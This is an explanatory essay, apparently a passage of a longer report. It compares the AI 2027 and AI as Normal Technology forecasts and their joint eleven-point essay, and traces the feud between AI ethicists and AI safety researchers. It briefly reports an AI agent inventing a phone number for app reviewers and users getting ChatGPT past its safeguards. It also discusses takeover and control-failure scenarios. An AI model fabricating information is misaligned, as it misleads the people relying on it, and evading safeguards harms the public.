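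The comparison doesn't give the worried side much support either. Even the experts gave the actual AI results an average probability of only about 25%, and a correct forecast that AI will win a mathematics medal is not evidence about whether it will try to harm anyone. The questions that resolve in 2030 are closer to the dispute. They include most of the cruxes from the 2023 study and a tournament question on whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

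## What did the authors of two opposed forecasts agree on when they wrote together?

In April 2025 two small teams published opposite forecasts of AI's effect on the world. Both teams know the technology well, unlike most of the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study. They debated each other, criticised each other in writing and, that November, published a joint essay listing eleven points of agreement. One of the forecasts they shared is already out of date.

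### The two forecasts

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting the next few years of AI, and OpenAI hired him a year later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he left in 2024 after a public dispute and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then research at a leading American company. Each generation of AI builds a better one, superintelligence arrives about two years after the scenario's publication, and the United States and China race each other to control it. Humanity survives only if the systems share its values. The authors considered the scenario plausible but somewhat faster than their own best guesses.

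*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, came out two weeks later by coincidence. It compares AI to electricity. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and the later ones can take decades. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than twenty years to develop, because errors on real roads are dangerous and developers could extend testing only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most mental work in the long run. Their main claim is that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, so even a sudden jump in capability would change the world gradually.

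### Debates and rebuttals

Kokotajlo debated both Narayanan and Kapoor. Lifland debated Kapoor on 6 May 2025, and the blogger dkalish describes that debate in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slow forecast was plausible, though he thought a fast one much more likely. They differed most over work. Kapoor expected many people to keep jobs monitoring and checking AI systems, while Lifland thought AI would soon do the checking better too. But both wanted companies to be more open about what their models can do, and governments to prepare for shocks such as sudden job losses.

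The written exchange went less well. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, beginning with their claim that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that software for hospitals and courts often still relies on decades-old statistical methods. AI Futures Project answered that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can consult ChatGPT without asking the hospital, and in one study 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The critics also argued that the *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, and that the companies already use their own latest models.

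The critics also doubted that there is any fixed limit on how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so they argued that the delay may only show that current systems learn inefficiently from data. Their "key point of disagreement" was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. They complained that Narayanan and Kapoor had treated it as a minor issue.

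Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They thought the critique, which they attributed to Alexander, mostly didn't address their arguments, and they declined to answer it point by point. They had said little about self-improvement because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. In their view, the main obstacles are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

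The two teams also read the adoption figures differently. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. So they disagreed about the present as well as the future. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that new evidence seemed to make each side more certain of its own interpretation.

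#### Why a middle position is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it is difficult to find the position many readers had looked for, halfway between the two forecasts, because each forecast rests on its own account of how technology changes society. Combining half of each may produce a theory that contradicts itself. They added that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong altogether and not just in the details.

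This is a good objection to blending the two explanations, but it doesn't apply to splitting credence between them. A person can consistently give each explanation a 50% chance of being right and prepare for both.

The guide also shows that the normal technology view is hard to test quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August 2025, shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. Their theory is more about AI's effects than its abilities, so monthly news about what AI can do provides little evidence for or against it. They did concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

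### The workshop that couldn't find a disagreement

The two sides had made more progress in person. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed two-day workshop on how far AI might automate AI research. Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, attended. They looked for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise they found none, because their predictions for the next few years were largely the same.

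*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), found that participants easily talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Those who expected an explosion pictured AI doing a growing share of the research, with each improvement speeding up the next. Others relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that implies the slowest part of a process limits the whole. A third possibility was that researchers would keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

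These theories are hard to tell apart early on. If AI does half of the research a hundred times faster and people do the other half at their old speed, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 99% of it a hundred times faster, the whole goes about 50 times faster. The theories therefore diverge most when only a few tasks are left, because they make different predictions about whether AI will ever do those. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in 2021 when they looked for short-term events to bet on.

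Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. At the time of the workshop, for example, AI systems were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect a quick fix. If AI automates many research tasks, the person expecting slow progress can reply that those were the easy ones. In the odds calculation described earlier, each side gives the evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it hardly changes anyone's credence.

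### The eleven points

After the workshop, Carlini brought the two teams together and wrote a first draft, drawing on conversations there, at the Curve conference and elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor then revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

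Much of the essay depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do with their minds, at least as well and more cheaply. Five of the eleven points are forecasts.

| Shared forecast | What the authors still disputed |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | When that will be |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether anyone could build it that soon |
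| AI may outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks (standard tests for AI) by 2027 or 2028 | How much those scores reveal about real work |
| Strong AGI will probably not exist before 2029. In early 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks and will not independently discover new science | How long such weaknesses will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |

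The other six points mostly concern policy. The authors agreed that alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They opposed letting current systems control critical infrastructure such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They wanted developers to be open about safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand AI. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They also agreed that rapid AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and that governments should watch for it.

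These policies are more specific than a general call for caution. The two sides support several of them for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that outside controls can manage the dangers of AI even if alignment stays unsolved. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect such controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people, so they consider alignment essential. But both sides supported auditing and restrictions on what AI may control for the systems of 2025.

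Some of the forecasts are worded so loosely that almost any outcome would fit them. The authors thought it "possible" that AI would soon beat the benchmarks, and none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. They said much more firmly that AI will not independently discover new science.

#### Ability or experience?

The deepest remaining dispute is over what holds AI back. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it is mainly a lack of ability, and they expect that once AI can do all of AI research, it will quickly gain the other abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI system also needs contact with the world in which it will work. They doubt that a company could produce strong AGI in the laboratory by training larger language models, because the system would have to learn from real use, which takes time.

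Toner and colleagues identify two points that research could clarify through measurement: how much data AI systems need to learn new tasks, and how well training in simulation carries over to reality. Both affect how quickly an AI that excels at AI research could make progress in another field, such as medicine. It might soon make important discoveries if it can learn the subject from a few examples and test most of its ideas in simulation. But progress could take years, even for a brilliant AI, if it needs large amounts of new data and must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next.

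### How the shared forecasts have fared

The benchmark forecast looks accurate so far. By April 2026, models had begun to reach the top scores on most major benchmarks (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*).

The same researchers gave an AI agent the less tidy task of building a simple iPhone app and getting it through Apple's review process, which involved writing a privacy policy and filling in forms as well as programming. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where its login details were, invented a phone number for the reviewers, and needed a person to step in once. This fits the essay's forecast that AI would become very capable while still making mistakes that a competent person wouldn't. A single test is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are, though.

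The forecast about scientific discovery has fared much worse. On 20 May 2026, six months after the essay, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The mathematician Daniel Litt described it as "produced autonomously by an AI" (quoted in Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem*, 2026).

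On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find better approximate solutions than a standard method gives. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that people had understood hardly any of the new proofs. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her, compared the text to something written on psychedelics.

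On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof took up 17 million lines of Lean code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that every step was valid.

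#### Was it independent, and was it science?

The forecast was about early 2029, but an ability that AI has in 2026 is unlikely to be gone by then. Whether the forecast has already failed depends on how "independently" and "science" are defined.

The Riemann proof is a poor test of AI's independence. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler problem, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Erdős result is a much better test, since Litt credited it to the AI alone. The Unique Games proof also seems hard to credit to human guidance, since experts could barely follow it. People had posed both problems, but a human mathematician who solves a famous old problem has still made an independent discovery. By April 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's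 *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), some systems were also proposing their own conjectures, proving them and checking the proofs with very little human help.

The authors could still say that they meant the experimental sciences, where a researcher has to choose a question, collect data and notice when an approach isn't working. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 paper by Peter Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and others, offers some support for this. The researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that the agents gave up their most ambitious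 aims within a day, spent less than half of their budget for AI models and answered criticism mainly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were judging. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate. But the result suggests that mathematics is a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research direction is promising.

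The forecast was wrong about mathematics if its words are given their ordinary meaning, but it may still turn out to be right about research that depends on experiments and open-ended judgement.

The authors' underlying mistake was probably about the order of events. They described discovery as coming with strong AGI, which they thought was at least several years away. But AI solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics while it still failed at much more ordinary research.

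### Why opponents can be wrong together

People trust a claim more when opponents agree on it, but their agreement is stronger evidence only if their errors are independent. If a pessimist and an optimist studied a question separately and both expected AI to make no scientific discoveries by 2029, two different lines of reasoning would seem to support the same answer. In this case, their errors probably weren't independent.

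The two teams had been talking to each other for months and followed the same news. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how opinion about AI turned sceptical in the second half of 2025, while the teams were writing, and swung back early in 2026. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts moved the same way. Between their scenario and the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the same question, found that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their related forecasts for superhuman programming earlier in the first quarter of 2026. So the teams wrote their shared forecast when the more worried side was unusually cautious about how soon AGI would arrive.

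The essay's form also hid how unsure some of its authors were. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. But the essay stated flatly that AI would be unable to discover new science, so readers couldn't tell whether an author was 55% or 95% sure. If each author had given a probability, the agreement might have looked much weaker.

Opponents also have little reason to examine a claim they both accept. Kapoor and Kokotajlo each had a strong motive to find errors in the other's theory, but neither had anything to gain by attacking a sentence they had written together. A shared claim can still be wrong, as when both opposing groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament were wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad.

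The failed forecast barely weakens the policy points. Independent audits and whistleblower protection would be useful whether or not AI can prove theorems. The Erdős result even strengthens the case for openness, because the model that produced it was not available to the public and outsiders learned what it could do only when OpenAI decided to tell them.

It is less clear which team's view the proofs support. They suggest that AI's abilities are growing faster than either team had expected, which fits *AI 2027* better. But Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a breakthrough shouldn't count against them, and proving a theorem doesn't involve hospitals, factories or voters. Toner and colleagues had predicted this kind of stalemate.

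### The missing metrics

At the end of the joint essay, the two teams said they were working together on measurements that would show which future was coming, and told readers to "stay tuned". More than a year later, they do not appear to have published any joint measurements, though each team has developed its own.

Kapoor and Narayanan joined 15 other researchers in CRUX, the project behind the iPhone app test. CRUX studies how AI handles long, messy real-world tasks. Its members have varied expectations about AI, but no *AI 2027* author was on the team that launched it. No *AI 2027* author signed the July paper on open-ended research either, though Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they would like "adversarial collaborators" for later studies.

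In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with reality and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Newman objected on his blog, Second Thoughts, that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. He noted that, by the project's own estimate, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, although company revenue was at 80%. The two sides therefore still disagreed about how the scenario was holding up, even with a published score based on one side's own predictions.

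By the middle of 2026 the project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Its preferred measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. In the simplest version of the project's model, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so

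months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a target of 20, at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Those estimates put the target about 21 months away, in the spring of 2028. That date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well.

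| Present uplift | Source of the figure | Months to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks underestimates the effect | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's own estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate it | 13 |

If the two teams agreed on how to measure uplift, both could track the same number. That number would test only part of the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI makes programmers twenty times faster and still deny that this will quickly transform anything outside the AI companies. A fair set of metrics would also have to cover effects outside those companies, such as how much AI changes the work of hospitals and law firms.

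AI companies own most of the useful data about AI research, so outsiders depend on whatever the companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how companies divide their research spending, the size of the tasks they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of the public ones. In their joint essay, both teams asked for more openness, and without it they may be unable to keep their promise.

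## How did AI safety researchers and AI ethicists fall out?

Arvind Narayanan, who debated the *AI 2027* team and then wrote an essay with them, also co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. Few other researchers known for studying AI's present harms have worked so closely with people who fear AI could cause human extinction. AI ethicists and AI safety researchers both think companies build and release AI carelessly, but they have spent years attacking each other in open letters, essays and social media posts, and have seldom argued face to face.

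### Separate origins

AI safety and AI ethics began as separate fields. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century worries about controlling machines. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might carry out a badly stated purpose too fast for people to stop it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper about the quarrel, explains that many later members of the AI safety field came from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Rationalists use websites such as LessWrong to discuss how to reason better, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

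AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms and out of the academic study of science, technology and power. In a typical study from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Anyone could repeat the test, and it concerned people who were already alive, whereas safety researchers were mostly reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

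The two groups also published in different places. Ethicists gained two conferences of their own in 2018, while safety researchers had no comparable peer-reviewed conference and often released their work as preprints and blog posts. The groups' names caused resentment too. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" once meant practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. When the phrase came to mean preventing extinction, it seemed to imply that the harm biased programs did to people was not a safety problem.

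The first complaints date from the mid-2010s, when Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's warnings had made extinction a popular subject. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru recalled asking Musk in 2015, when she was a doctoral student, why he worried about AI when climate change was the real existential risk. She said he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human but AI could.

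In June 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford made a similar complaint in the New York Times. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom it might be the worst threat from AI, while people who already faced discrimination were suffering AI's effects. That October, she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in Nature that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Ethicists were making this argument six years before ChatGPT, when AI safety was still a small field with little influence on governments.

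### Early peace proposals

Several researchers tried to prevent a split. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in Nature Machine Intelligence that dividing people into "near-term" and "long-term" camps was a mistake, because the two sets of problems were connected. For example, rules and institutions made for today's systems will shape how governments handle more powerful ones.

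Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: whether a problem comes from present or future AI, how soon its effects will be felt, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. Face recognition, for example, already exists but might help a dictatorship stay in power for generations, so neither label fits.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two groups could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons without having to agree on principles.

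These proposals did not end the quarrel. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh as well as Stix and Maas, but treats the conflict as unresolved. He also wants to drop the phrase "long-term", since many experts had come to expect the decisive breakthrough within ten years. More fundamentally, the proposals treated the dispute as an intellectual misunderstanding about time. By 2021 it was also about who had lost a job, who had rich donors and whom governments listened to, and clearer definitions could do little about that. Several of the researchers who made the proposals had worked at institutes that study existential risk, so ethicists who distrusted those institutes may not have seen these researchers as neutral.

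### The Stochastic Parrots affair

By 2020 Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell (no relation to Melanie Mitchell, who spoke at the Munk Debate). Colleagues asked the team what to consider when building large language models. Gebru had been forwarding them Emily Bender's Twitter posts, and she asked Bender for a paper to cite instead, as she told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure. The two then wrote one with Mitchell and others, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

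"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that ever larger language models did harm that their makers ignored. Training them uses a lot of energy, and the paper cited an estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The paper called this unfair, because people in the Maldives may lose their homes to rising seas while companies build the largest models for English and not for the language Maldivians speak. Google researchers later calculated that the emissions estimate was far too high, but the argument about fairness doesn't depend on the exact number.

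The paper's second concern was the training text. OpenAI had chosen the web pages for an earlier model, GPT-2, by following links from the discussion site Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men. A model trained on such text will overrepresent the views of people who post a lot online. Companies also collect far more text than anyone can check.

Bender and Gebru argued that a language model doesn't understand what it writes. They called it a stochastic (random) parrot because it joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may then trust the text too much. Bender and Gebru recommended that developers choose and document their data carefully and ask who might be harmed before they build anything.

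Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She refused unless they met conditions that included telling her who had objected, and said that otherwise she would discuss a date for leaving. On 2 December 2020 the company told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. According to Time, Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

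This was a dispute between a company and employees who criticised its products, and AI safety researchers had no part in it. But it affected how ethicists saw what came later. They had lost jobs for warning about language models, and within a few years AI companies were hiring people to study whether such models might take over the world. A few safety researchers also made matters worse. Less than four weeks after Gebru left Google, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a remark about people in "AI ethics" that even Häggström, who is on his side, calls snide.

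### Gebru's case against effective altruism

Gebru's first long attack on the safety field, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, appeared in Wired on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed that month. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

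Gebru argued that the people who warned about all-powerful AI were also paying for the race to build it. Musk and other wealthy men who feared extinction had funded OpenAI, whose work pushed other companies to build larger models. In her view, effective altruists' money had shaped what students and universities counted as AI safety, while the low-paid workers who labelled data and the artists whose work companies took got no help.

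Her essay made one claim about funding and another about whether powerful AI is dangerous. The first was largely correct, since effective altruists helped fund both OpenAI and Anthropic. But this does not settle whether powerful AI is dangerous, because people can help cause a danger and still describe it accurately.

The same month, Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year at OpenAI, gave a talk on AI safety in Texas. He admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival groups in a Monty Python film that hate each other more than they hate the Romans.

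ChatGPT soon gave both sides a reason to cooperate. Users got it to write racist insults and explain how to cook methamphetamine, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. Scott Alexander wrote on 12 December that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared killer robots should join forces at once, because "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". The two groups were nevertheless in open conflict three months later.

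### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and it eventually received more than 30,000 signatures. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter's main questions, including whether people should automate away all the jobs and "risk loss of control of our civilization".

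The letter's first footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could endanger humanity. Bender and Gebru had argued that people overestimate how intelligent language models are, which is nearly the reverse. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing a paper meant only that its writers would endorse the sentence it was cited for, but they rejected that sentence. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

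On 31 March the paper's four listed authors replied jointly in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They traced the letter to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future.

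| Question | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | AI that people can't control, along with propaganda and lost jobs | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and power in few hands |
| What should happen first? | A pause of at least six months | Laws that make companies disclose their data and model designs |
| Who should decide? | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not tech leaders, nor academics who depend on their money, but the people AI affects most |
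| Should AI-made media carry a watermark? | Yes | Yes |

So the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the present harms, since its first question was whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda. But they were right that it did not mention exploited workers or data theft. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", and this objection did not depend on forecasts. If people think of AI as a mind that acts on its own, they may blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it.

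The exchange drew outside attention to the quarrel, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note in a later version of the paper on binary thinking. Before March 2023, few people outside the two fields knew about the quarrel.

### Hinton and the earlier critics

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The next day a CNN interviewer asked him why he hadn't supported Gebru and others who had criticised Google from inside. Hinton said that their concerns were rather different from his and not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over.

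Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who had helped organise employee protests there, told Fast Company that Hinton was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" and hadn't shown up when younger people with much more to lose were taking risks. She found it stunning that anyone could deny that the present harms were existential for the people suffering them.

Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to the whole species, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to someone's life or livelihood, which is closer to the everyday sense. By Hinton's definition, his statement was almost a tautology, because no form of discrimination could kill all humans. But he sounded as if he was ranking victims, and he didn't answer the question, which was about solidarity with colleagues.

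He put it more carefully in Rolling Stone that August. He still thought machines replacing humans as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

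The organisers kept the statement short so that people with different views could sign. For ethicists, the signatures of Altman and Hassabis mattered more than the wording. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask the companies they ran to do anything. Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" in The Atlantic that week. A few days later, at a festival in Berlin, she said there was no evidence that AI was "on the brink of malevolent superintelligence or ever will be". In late June Nature, which had published Crawford and Calo's article seven years earlier, ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

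The investor Marc Andreessen attacked the extinction warnings in the same week as Whittaker. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, noticed that the two partly agreed. Both called the fears unscientific. Like many critics of the large companies, Andreessen also warned that the rules the worried camp wanted could protect a cartel of those companies. But he wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, while Whittaker wanted to restrain the industry.

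In an essay that summer, Bender called talk of a "schism" ahistorical, because the people who worried about superintelligence had never been part of her field. She also wrote that rich men might prefer to worry about superintelligence because they were "unlikely to experience harm from ‘AI’ unless everyone else on the planet does first".

### The TESCREAL article

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the 2022 argument in *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements that hope technology will transform human beings, bring superintelligence or spread intelligence through space. Torres had written about existential risk while belonging to the longtermist community, but later left it. In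 the Truthdig article *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the same people, such as Bostrom, were involved in several of these movements, and that listing every connection had become unmanageable. Gebru was mainly interested in eugenics.

The article's main historical claim is that the wish to build AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres argue that in both cases a small elite ranks beings by intelligence and plans a better kind of person. Some of the links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996.

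They also made an engineering argument that got less attention. Engineers normally say what a product is for and then test whether it does that safely. Nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything for everyone, so they argued that trying to build AGI is unsafe in itself. They recommended building narrow systems for defined tasks. Many safety researchers would accept most of that, and some campaign for it.

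Replies focused on the history. The writer Ozy Brennan argued in Asterisk that the seven movements were much less united than the acronym implied. Häggström accused Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology", by which he meant digging up old connections to discredited ideas instead of asking whether AI was dangerous. He also pointed out that they had quoted Hinton's remark from Rolling Stone without its last fourteen words, in which Hinton called bias and discrimination urgent. The cut was unfair to Hinton, although he ranked the two threats in the same order in the full remark.

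An idea's origins don't show whether it is false, but the article is stronger as evidence about people's motives. Torres argued in a podcast that even safety researchers who want a slowdown will rejoin the AI race once they believe alignment is solved. Häggström had thought it absurd to group safety researchers with people who want faster AI, but after reading Torres he admitted there was some evidence for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and then carried on racing.

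### What safety researchers said about ethicists

Häggström found that ethicists were making almost all of the demands for the other side to be quiet, although when he began his essay he had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention. In his experience, safety researchers hardly ever complained about the ethicists' work, but they did complain that ethicists called talk of extinction harmful and wanted it to stop.

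That is probably true of published statements, but it makes the safety side look more generous than it was. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* collects grievances from both sides. Some safety researchers had dismissed the ethicists' concerns as dumb or as arguments about status, and some had gloated over the press coverage of extinction. Others compared work on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Safety researchers, in turn, resented words such as "fetish" and "pseudo-religious", and thought that ethicists dismissed AI's progress by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". One person described a taboo against mentioning the danger, saying that anyone who did could expect to "be mocked and treated like a crazy person". Because feelings were so strong, the paper withholds some of its references and does not name the people it thanks.

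Häggström also offered psychological explanations for why ethicists rejected existential risk, which he warned were the most speculative part of his essay. He suggested that ethicists had joked about the Terminator films so often that they had come to believe their own jokes. He also thought that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups might struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. Finally, he partly blamed his own side, the safety researchers, for making the danger sound remote by talking about trillions of future lives when they could have said that everyone alive today might die.

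The last suggestion is useful because safety researchers can act on it. The other two explain why opponents believe something without showing that they are wrong, which is the fault Häggström finds in Gebru and Torres. He justified his explanations by saying that ethicists rarely gave good arguments against existential risk. But many ethicists had never tried to refute it, and thought that those who predict a catastrophe should first provide evidence.

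He ended by asking ethicists and safety researchers to unite against accelerationists, who want AI companies to race ahead without rules. He noted that each possible pair of these three groups had already allied somewhere. In Toronto, for example, Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an ethicist, had debated on the same side as Yann LeCun, whom he counts as an accelerationist.

### Meeting face to face

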